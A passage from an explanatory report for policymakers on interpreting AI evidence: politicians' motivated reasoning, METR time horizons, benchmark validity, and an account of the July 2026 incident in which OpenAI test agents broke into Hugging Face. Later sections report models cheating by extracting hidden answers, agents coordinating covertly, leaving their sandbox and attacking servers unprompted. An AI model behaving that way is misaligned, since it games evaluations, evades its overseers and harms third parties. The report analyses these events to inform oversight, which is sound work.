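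With neutral labels, 73 to 77% of councillors chose correctly. Labels made a large difference to those with the strongest views. The researchers estimate that 84 to 98% of them chose correctly when the correct answer suited their views, but only 38 to 61% did when it did not. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The effect of prior views was statistically clear in three of the four comparisons, and it was about as large among Danish citizens.

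The school with 107 satisfied parents looks better until you work out the share of parents satisfied at each school, which may explain this result. A councillor who likes the first impression can stop there, while one who dislikes it has a reason to keep looking. This is a guess, because the experiment did not record how anyone reached an answer. Baekgaard and colleagues also acknowledge that some councillors may have drawn on what they already knew about public and private schools. That can be reasonable, but they were told to judge by the numbers shown.

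A further experiment tested whether more evidence would help. Councillors compared public and private rehabilitation services using one, three or five rows of results, with the same provider doing better in every row. These are the estimated shares of correct answers when the private provider was better.

| | Strongest supporters of private provision | Strongest supporters of public provision |
|---|---|---|
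| One row | 77% | 49% |
| Five rows | 92% | 42% |

The result only weakly supports the conclusion that more evidence makes politicians more biased. The gap grew mainly because the extra rows helped councillors who liked the answer. The fall from 49% to 42% could be chance, as could the growth in the gap when the public provider was better, and Baekgaard and colleagues urge caution. Still, four more rows of consistent figures did not help the councillors who were getting the answer wrong.

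Asking politicians to justify their answers may not help either. Christensen and Moynihan ran a similar experiment in which people had to write an argument for their answer. Members of the public then relied less on their attitudes, but politicians relied on them more. Politicians are practised at defending positions, and the exercise may have prompted them to do so again.

Some politicians avoid unwelcome evidence before reading it. *The Politics of Evidence Selection* tracked whether Austrian election candidates clicked on evidence on how benefit cuts reduce immigration or on how the cuts increase poverty among immigrants. Candidates of the far-right Freedom Party disproportionately chose the evidence that suited them, while centrist candidates chose more evenly.

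### Evidence that did change minds

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, found more hopeful evidence. He surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States and showed them established expert findings on three disputed subjects: needle exchanges for drug users, bans on genetically modified crops, and rent control. The findings were more welcome to Republicans on some subjects and to Democrats on others. Policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their side. Lee found this both when he compared policymakers with one another and when he compared the same people's answers at different points.

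A more recent experiment also found that evidence can change officials' views. In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University and three colleagues describe giving each of 232 elected local officials strong or weak evidence on two of four policies. Conservatives tend to favour two of the policies, focused deterrence of crime and stand-your-ground self-defence laws, and liberals tend to favour the other two, cash assistance and rent control. Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and weak evidence from one small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely changed it.

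This seems to contradict the finding that poor evidence persuades as well as good evidence, but that finding applied to studies reporting large effects. Bergan's team also used real evidence, so their strong and weak messages differed in content as well as quality. The strong message on cash assistance drew on scholarly reviews of US programmes, while the weak one cited a local news story about a small scheme in Birmingham, Alabama. An official might have found the strong message more persuasive because it covered more places, without considering the research methods.

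Ideology had no consistent effect on how officials rated the evidence. Conservatives found even strong evidence on cash assistance less convincing than others did. They were more willing than others to accept weak evidence on rent control, but this difference disappeared when the evidence was strong.

### Why the same people can misread a table and accept a finding

The Danish and American results most likely conflict because the evidence took different forms. The Danish councillors had to calculate the conclusion themselves, so they could make mistakes that favoured the answer they preferred. The policymakers in Lee's survey were given a conclusion that experts had already reached, which they could reject but were unlikely to misunderstand.

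The studies also measured different things. Baekgaard and colleagues counted correct answers and compared councillors with opposing views, whereas Lee measured whether people changed their minds. Suppose a supporter of rent control moves from 6 to 5 on a seven-point scale after reading a critical finding, and an opponent moves from 3 to 2. A researcher could truthfully report either that the evidence changed both people's views or that it left them as far apart as before.

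A subject's partisanship probably matters less than one might expect. Lee's policymakers shifted their views even on rent control and needle exchanges, which are politically contested. In Denmark, councillors' views distorted their reading of figures even on road maintenance, which is less political than schools, although only one of the two comparisons on roads was statistically clear.

Finally, some of these changes of mind may not last, because people who have just read an expert finding may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Nakajima tested this by asking the education officials in her study again six weeks after they had seen an estimate of how charter schools affected test scores. On average, they still gave nearly 20% of the weight in their judgement to the estimate and the rest to their earlier belief. The effect was large and lasting only among officials who had also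 read a short, accessible explanation of how researchers had produced the estimate.

### What this suggests for figures about AI

Applying these results to AI is an inference, and most of the elected politicians in these studies held local office. The best-supported prediction is that a large number will impress policymakers regardless of how it was produced. An MP who is told that a model deceived its user in 80% of test runs may react to the 80% without asking how many runs there were or whether the test resembled ordinary use. A company can benefit from the same reaction by announcing that its safeguards block 99% of attacks.

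An MP who already opposes regulation is more likely to misread a chart than a sentence stating what the chart shows. Showing her four more charts probably won't help. The sentence should also explain how researchers got the figure. "It solved 140 of 200 security problems that take a professional about an hour" is easier for her to interpret than "it scored 70%" on a test she has never heard of. It also includes the sample size, which participants in Vivalt and Coville's study used better than an equivalent confidence interval.

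Lee's result is less useful where AI experts disagree, because he used established findings, and few exist on whether humans could lose control of future systems. An MP who hears opposing conclusions from two distinguished scientists can choose the one she prefers, much as some Austrian candidates chose their interpretation.

The preference for good news is harder to apply to AI, because the same result can be good news to one person and bad news to another. A minister who hopes AI will bring economic growth may welcome evidence that it is becoming more capable and resist a figure about the harm it could do. If so, he could leave a balanced briefing more convinced of AI's power than of its dangers.

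Motivated reasoning also requires an existing view to protect. The MPs who had no firm view on AI in the 2023 poll may read AI figures roughly as the Danish councillors read the table about schools A and B, making ordinary mistakes but showing no consistent bias. Figures would probably influence them less if their parties took firm, opposing positions on AI.

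## What do benchmarks and trend lines say, and where do lay readers go wrong?

The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors study the chart as obsessively as AI researchers do, and that METR set out to help policymakers and the public understand the pace of progress. The chart plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work.

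A model's time horizon is a much narrower measure than it sounds. An MP who hears that a model has a time horizon of 16 hours may think she could leave it to work alone for that long. The measure is easiest to understand by following how METR produces it.

### How METR gets a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and describes the current version in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models.

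1. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning (the techniques behind AI models). The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take many hours.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on estimates.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
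4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this step too. Because of the logarithm, the curve treats the step from one hour to two as equal to the step from two hours to four.
5. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has a simple formula. Let t be the time a task takes a person, h the 50% time horizon, and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Then:

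chance of success ÷ chance of failure = (h / t)^b

When t equals h, the right-hand side is 1, so success and failure are equally likely. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. From those two figures we can calculate that b is about 0.58 and draw the rest of the curve.

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Predicted chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
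|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The model succeeds four times out of five only on tasks less than a tenth as long as those it completes half the time. Even 80% is a low standard for most purposes, since few people would keep an accountant who got one tax return in five wrong. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

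Official reports also have to choose a success rate. Bengio and colleagues said agents could "reliably" finish half-hour tasks, which is close to the task length for Claude Opus 4.5 at an 80% success rate. Anthropic could accurately have said "nearly five hours" about the same model by using a lower success rate.

The choice of success rate can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, cites METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5, released three months later, had a 50% horizon more than twice as long, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. These are only two models, though, and METR finds very similar trends at both success rates over longer periods.

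### What the hours leave out

The hours in a time horizon are the time a person would need to do the task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an MP can't infer from the figure how long a model can work unsupervised. The people METR timed had about five years' relevant experience on average, but they were new to each project. Someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner, and METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would take.

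A model with a 50% success rate can also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The model is more useful than 50% suggests if its users can tell beforehand which tasks it will fail, but otherwise somebody has to check everything it does.

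An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. METR's tasks have clear goals and answers that software can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has fully written down. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but from very different levels.

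In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart is nearly worthless. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and he concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers. He is right that the chart can't settle that question, but it does clearly show that newer models can handle harder programming tasks than older ones.

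Qualifications like these tend to get lost before a figure reaches a policymaker. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises METR's technical report for stating its limits carefully but complains that METR's blog and tweets left them out. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says readers took the original study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. The study did not claim this, and Second Thoughts reads it as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

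Figures from inside AI companies give some idea of how much difference messy work makes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

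Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasters exaggerate. He calculates that at an 80% success rate, agents handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's chart to current models give tasks 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI leads with agents completing "nearly half" of two-to-four-hour tasks, while Naam leads with 16 minutes. Most of the difference comes from the success rate each chose, but a minister who received both on the same day might think one was wrong.

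OpenAI and METR also measure task length differently. OpenAI estimates how long a task would take its own researchers, who know its systems, while METR times outsiders. Naam estimates that outsiders take up to ten times as long. That would leave a factor of three or four, which he attributes to the messiness of real work. He also adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so the 16-minute figure is his own estimate.

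METR has since added more open-ended work to its tests, and published the results in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update includes much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

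### What a doubling time means

METR's most quoted result is the doubling time, the time it takes for the horizon of the best models to double. If D is the doubling time in days, the horizon grows each year by a factor of:

2^(365 / D)

If the horizon doubles every 207 days, close to the seven months in METR's original paper, it will be about 3.4 times as long after a year. If it doubles every 89 days, it will be about 17 times as long, although that rate sounds only a little more than twice as fast. Starting from 4 hours 49 minutes, the horizon would reach about 16 hours after a year at the slower rate and about 83 hours, or two working weeks, at the faster one.

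Both rates can come from the same chart. In January, METR (2026) recalculated its trend with 228 tasks instead of 170 and got a different rate for each starting year.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

An advocate can quote the bottom row to alarm a committee, while a company can reassure it with the top one. If progress really has sped up, the bottom row is the better guide to next year, but it uses the fewest models, so a couple of unusual results affect it more.

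The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or growth of about ten times a year, compared with 89 days on the new set. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest, although the results for the best models depend heavily on long tasks.

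ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans could affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of his analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and an error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So the claim "doubling every few months" deserves more confidence than a horizon of "16 hours", as long as the tasks stay the same. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

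Doublings of AI time horizons may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons rose from about four minutes in March 2023 to about 40 in December 2024, so some of their apparently fast progress may have come from passing through the range where longer tasks are hardly harder.

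### Straight lines, curves and logarithmic charts

An MP who sees two points on a chart will probably extend them in her head, and her forecast will depend heavily on whether she assumes linear or exponential growth. On METR's newer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. Linear growth would add 260 minutes every further nine months, while exponential growth would multiply the horizon by 5.3.

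| Date | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 10 hours | 28 hours |
| May 2027 | 14 hours | 152 hours |
| February 2028 | 18 hours | 809 hours |

By February 2028, the straight-line projection reaches a little over two working days, while the exponential one reaches about 20 working weeks. A legislator who expects straight-line growth might reasonably leave AI to the next parliament.

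People tend to extend trends in a straight line, so they underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it keeps multiplying. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people rapidly growing series, as numbers or as graphs, and asked them to extend them by intuition. Often two-thirds of them gave answers below 10% of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them didn't help, and neither did everyday experience of things that grow.

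The bias became a political matter during the pandemic. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing*, ran three studies on Americans in late March 2020. Participants perceived the exponential growth in cases as roughly linear. Those who received instructions on avoiding this mistake expected faster growth and supported social distancing more. Both this result and the 1975 one may well be right, though they seem to conflict, because the instructions differed and a warning can raise people's estimates without making them accurate.

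Nobody appears to have tried this with legislators and AI, and the analogy with COVID-19 is limited. An official who correctly extended a curve of infections knew roughly what would follow, namely more patients in hospital, whereas one who correctly extends METR's curve knows how models will score on programming tasks but still has to work out how that will affect people.

The scale of a chart can also mislead lay readers. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart is usually drawn on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, equal distances up the page represent equal multiplications, so exponential growth looks like a straight line. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) tested such charts on the American public in *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*. About 84% of people who saw COVID-19 deaths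 on an ordinary scale answered a basic question about the graph correctly, compared with about 41% of those who saw them on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions and had different policy preferences.

On an ordinary linear scale, the early years look flat and the latest model appears to shoot up, but the chart would look like this at almost any point in a period of exponential growth. An advocate may do better to leave out the chart and write that the best models went from one-hour tasks to five-hour tasks in nine months.

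That sentence leaves open whether the growth will continue. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth that will later level off also looks exponential at first, so a good fit so far can't rule out a later slowdown.

The most recent measurements are also too imprecise to separate the two projections. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, the straight line above predicts a horizon of about 6.5 hours and the exponential predicts 8.5. METR's estimate was 12 hours, above both, but Lee notes that its confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its limit was. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks, so when an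 MP hears "at least 16 hours", the figure mostly reflects the limit of the test.

Forecasters who know the trend well can still guess too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that the horizon would most likely be 24 hours at the end of 2026. The forecast took the doubling time into account and added a bit in case progress had sped up, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached half of the 24 hours by February.

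### One model, several scores

Researchers have to make choices before they can report a score, and most readers never hear about those choices. When METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR could count those attempts as failures, leave them out or count them as successes, and it published the result of each choice (METR, 2026).

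| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours |

Each rule can be defended. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but it has reached the goal, which may matter more to someone worried about what AI can do on a computer. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so that rule is less neutral than it sounds. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

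METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but a newspaper could have printed any of them and attributed it to METR. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

The software that connects a model to a test can also affect the score. When METR switched to new testing software, it ran the same tasks with both versions. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 minutes with the new. Some of that gap may be chance, but o3 scored significantly higher on the tasks with the old version. METR concluded that the model was somewhat sensitive to the software, including the wording of its prompts.

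Sometimes the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the benchmark AI companies competed over most. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82) had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Because the flawed checks lower a model's score and the earlier exposure raises it, a reader could not tell whether the score was too high or too low.

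A benchmark can also stop being informative when most leading models score close to the maximum, which researchers call saturation. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, but its scores are not comparable with those on the old one. A policymaker who follows one benchmark may mistake saturation for a slowdown in AI progress, and one who sees a low score on a new benchmark may think AI has got worse. METR designed the time horizon partly to avoid this problem, since tasks from different benchmarks can be placed on one scale by how long they take people. But the time horizon also stops being informative when models solve the longest tasks.

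In one important case, outsiders can't examine the choices at all. On 5 November 2026, METR reported on 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. Its main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying the data could help competitors.

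How much AI contributed is also in dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. A legislator who can't see the redacted pages has to decide whom to trust, as she would with an expert statement.

Communicators have already turned the 1.9 into something easier to picture. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says she finds "twice as fast" hard to grasp. She tells her audience that in two years Claude went from a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo to an agent that could build an app alone, and that it then made as much progress again in one year, helping to settle an 87-year-old mathematical problem. These milestones probably make the figure easier to remember, as imagining a typical review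 did in the experiment by Graeber and colleagues. But Rodriguez picked them herself, and METR's index doesn't show that a mathematical proof equals two years of earlier progress. She also tells her audience about the redactions.

### From a score to a risk

Even a sound score on a good test may not support the claim someone bases on it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, suggests asking what exactly the person is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the two match. It separates things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities that it can't, such as intelligence.

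Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. A high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model can answer specialist science questions in general, since GPQA has no medicine or engineering questions and no open-ended ones. It hardly supports some developers' claim that their models reason like graduate students.

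To find such gaps, Salaudeen and colleagues list five kinds of validity, each with a question.

- Content validity: does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: do its results agree with an established standard?
- Construct validity: does it measure the quality it claims to measure?
- External validity: do the results hold in other settings?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people use the results?

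METR's time horizon does fairly well on these questions if the claim is that a model can do half of the well-specified programming tasks that take a newcomer five hours. If the claim is that the model can do five hours of a programmer's job, content and external validity become a problem, because the tasks leave out colleagues, changing goals and years of accumulated code. An MP can spot this without knowing the five terms by asking whoever brings her the figure for an example task, then asking a programmer in her constituency how much of the working day looks like that.

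Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify the risk of AI models. If the benchmarks don't measure what matters for safety, regulators could allow dangerous models or burden harmless ones.

A capability score doesn't measure risk, because harm also depends on who uses a model, for what, and with which safeguards. Safety benchmarks are meant to come closer, for example by counting how often a model complies with harmful requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. It found that 81% test only for risks that researchers already know about, and 79% mainly count passes and failures. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm. A benchmark that only counts failures would record insulting a user and helping someone make a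 poison as one failure each.

Engineers usually calculate risk as likelihood times severity, and a failure rate on a test supplies only part of the likelihood. Suppose two chatbots each comply with 1% of harmful requests, and each gets ten million requests a day. If one request in 10,000 to the first chatbot is harmful, it gets 1,000 harmful requests and complies with ten. If one in 1,000 to the second is harmful, it complies with 100. A minister who sees only that both chatbots are "99% safe" can't tell that the second complies with ten times as many harmful requests. Yu and colleagues likewise find that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in the risk they imply once real use is taken into account.

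### Tests made for policymakers

Most benchmark designers write for other researchers, who want to know whether a new method beats an old one. RAND, a large US think tank, designs some of its tests for officials instead. In the talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, based on slides by his colleague Ella Guest, Wei (2025) explains how RAND chooses what to test, how to test it and how to present the result.

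Wei describes a ladder of tests, each more realistic and more expensive than the one below. Multiple-choice questions, like those in GPQA, are at the bottom. Next come questions that a model answers in its own words, and then long tasks that take many steps. Human uplift studies are at the top. They usually assign people at random to work with or without an AI model and compare how well they do.

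A minister worried about biological weapons can learn from a multiple-choice score that a model knows a lot of biology, but a library also contains a lot of biology. An uplift study measures whether people get further with the model than without it, which is much closer to what she wants to know. It also takes far more money, time and expert help, so companies may have released a newer model by the time the results arrive.

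Wei assumes that a policymaker may have one minute to read a single page. A number alone is little use to her, so he recommends linking it to a specific way harm could happen, a threshold beyond which the risk would be unacceptable, and an action she can take, such as changing export controls. He also warns against reporting only the change since the last model. Each step may look harmless even as the total becomes large, so officials should see how much models have advanced over a longer period.

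This advice comes from practice, and Wei doesn't report testing whether it works. Some of it fits the experiments on officials, who gave more weight to a study's findings when they had read a short explanation of how researchers produced them. His advice on what to test is more debatable. He wants researchers to favour capabilities that would prompt policymakers to act, even if those are not the most worrying ones in isolation. That makes sense for a team with a limited budget and an audience that can only use the powers it has. But if every team followed it, officials would see very little evidence about dangers that no existing law covers.

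## What can an incident or a staged test show?

An MP who hears that AI agents broke into a company may conclude that AI can do such a thing, that it does so often, or that she knows why it happened. Each conclusion needs different evidence. One well-documented incident or staged test can prove that something is possible, but it is almost no help in estimating how often it happens, and it shows the cause only if investigators have looked for one. The best-documented recent incident is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

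### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where AI developers share models and datasets. No human had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI described the events in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation the same day (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

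The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it away from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to see what the models could do without them. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

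- In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software library that they could all reach. By the end of the month an OpenAI team had seen an agent do this, and had also seen agents get onto the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
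- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the library. OpenAI discovered an intrusion with administrator-level control, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents set up a new message board. Over the next five days about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, and about 700 took part. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.
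- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete as instructed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. Most agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. But OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

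OpenAI staged the test, but nobody staged the attack, so the break-in counts as an incident.

### Can it happen, and how often?

The case shows that hundreds of AI agents can coordinate a break-in at a real company without a human directing them. A minister whose adviser called this science fiction can now reject that claim. She doesn't have to rely on OpenAI's word, because Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

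Some finer details are less certain. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, and only six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

Even within this one incident, the rate of bad behaviour depends on which agents we count. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. The attackers were about 58% of the agents that used the message board. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack spread, over 90% joined it. An advocate could truthfully quote 90% and a company 3.5%.

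None of these percentages measures the chance that an AI agent will attack somebody. The agents read one another's messages and took assignments from one another, so the 700 are closer to one collective incident than to 700 independent ones.

Other industries have better ways to estimate how often rare disasters happen. Nuclear engineers list the ways a reactor can fail, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works when engineers can specify the failures in advance, which is a poor assumption for AI systems that can do many things in open-ended settings. For example, a list written in April 2026 would probably not have included agents passing notes through a software library.

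### Why did it happen?

The independent investigation addressed seven questions agreed with OpenAI, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators state that the report identifies any removal that was important to their conclusions.

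The public has mostly OpenAI's own account of the deeper causes. The company found that a training run behind the research model had increasingly rewarded elaborate cheating, and says this may have contributed. METR says a full investigation would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

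Legislators may have to take a position before then, and they will usually do so by telling a story about who or what was at fault. The political scientist Deborah Stone calls these "causal stories" in a work reprinted as *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022). *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, summarises the four kinds she describes.

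| Causal story | What caused the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Luck or fate | A flood |
| Intentional | Someone who knowingly did harm | Cigarette makers who kept selling after seeing evidence of harm |
| Mechanical | Something without a will of its own, which people designed or trained | A faulty alert system |
| Inadvertent | A well-meant action with unintended results | A school reform that leads teachers to teach to the test |

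The facts about Hugging Face fit more than one of these, and each version points to a different law.

In one version of the story, an AI escaped control. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on. One paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO". In Stone's terms this is a mechanical story, since people had trained the agents. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If the problem is what training produces, the obvious law would regulate how companies train powerful models and require tests before they use one, even internally. It might also limit how fast companies develop such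 models.

Others see a badly secured test, an inadvertent story in which OpenAI caused harm by accident while trying to measure a danger. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' written reasoning but had not switched it on for these tests. The company says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A legislator who accepts this account might propose standards for the places where companies test AI, like those governments set for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, but would have no particular reason to restrict the models themselves.

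Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) tells the third version, in which the company was negligent. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May, let a test continue in June and resumed testing in July, two days after finding that their own system had been compromised. The natural remedies in this version are liability for damage, fines and a duty to report warning signs.

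A story about negligence isn't quite an intentional story, because nothing in either investigation suggests that OpenAI wanted or expected the attack. But the more a speaker emphasises the warnings, the more OpenAI resembles the cigarette makers. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which applies Stone's work to AI, notes her argument that intentional stories are the easiest to turn into policy. This gives advocates of strict laws a reason to emphasise the warnings.

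People may also lean towards blaming humans without any encouragement. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants assigned more causality and blame to a human than to an AI system that had taken the same action. In another comparison, though, they blamed the AI more. The cases were invented, so the results are only weak evidence of how legislators would judge a real one.

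OpenAI accepts much of all three versions. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, failed as much as security did. OpenAI also concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals. But it emphasizes previously unknown flaws in the software library, which adds the story of an accident nobody could have foreseen. That story explains how the agents got out in July, but not why the tests were still running after the warnings in May and June.

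The three versions are compatible, so a legislator doesn't need to decide which one is true. But she does need to notice that a law addressing one cause does little about the others. For example, strict standards for test sites would not affect training, and a rule about training would not make the staff on call stop a test.

### Ten runs out of 122

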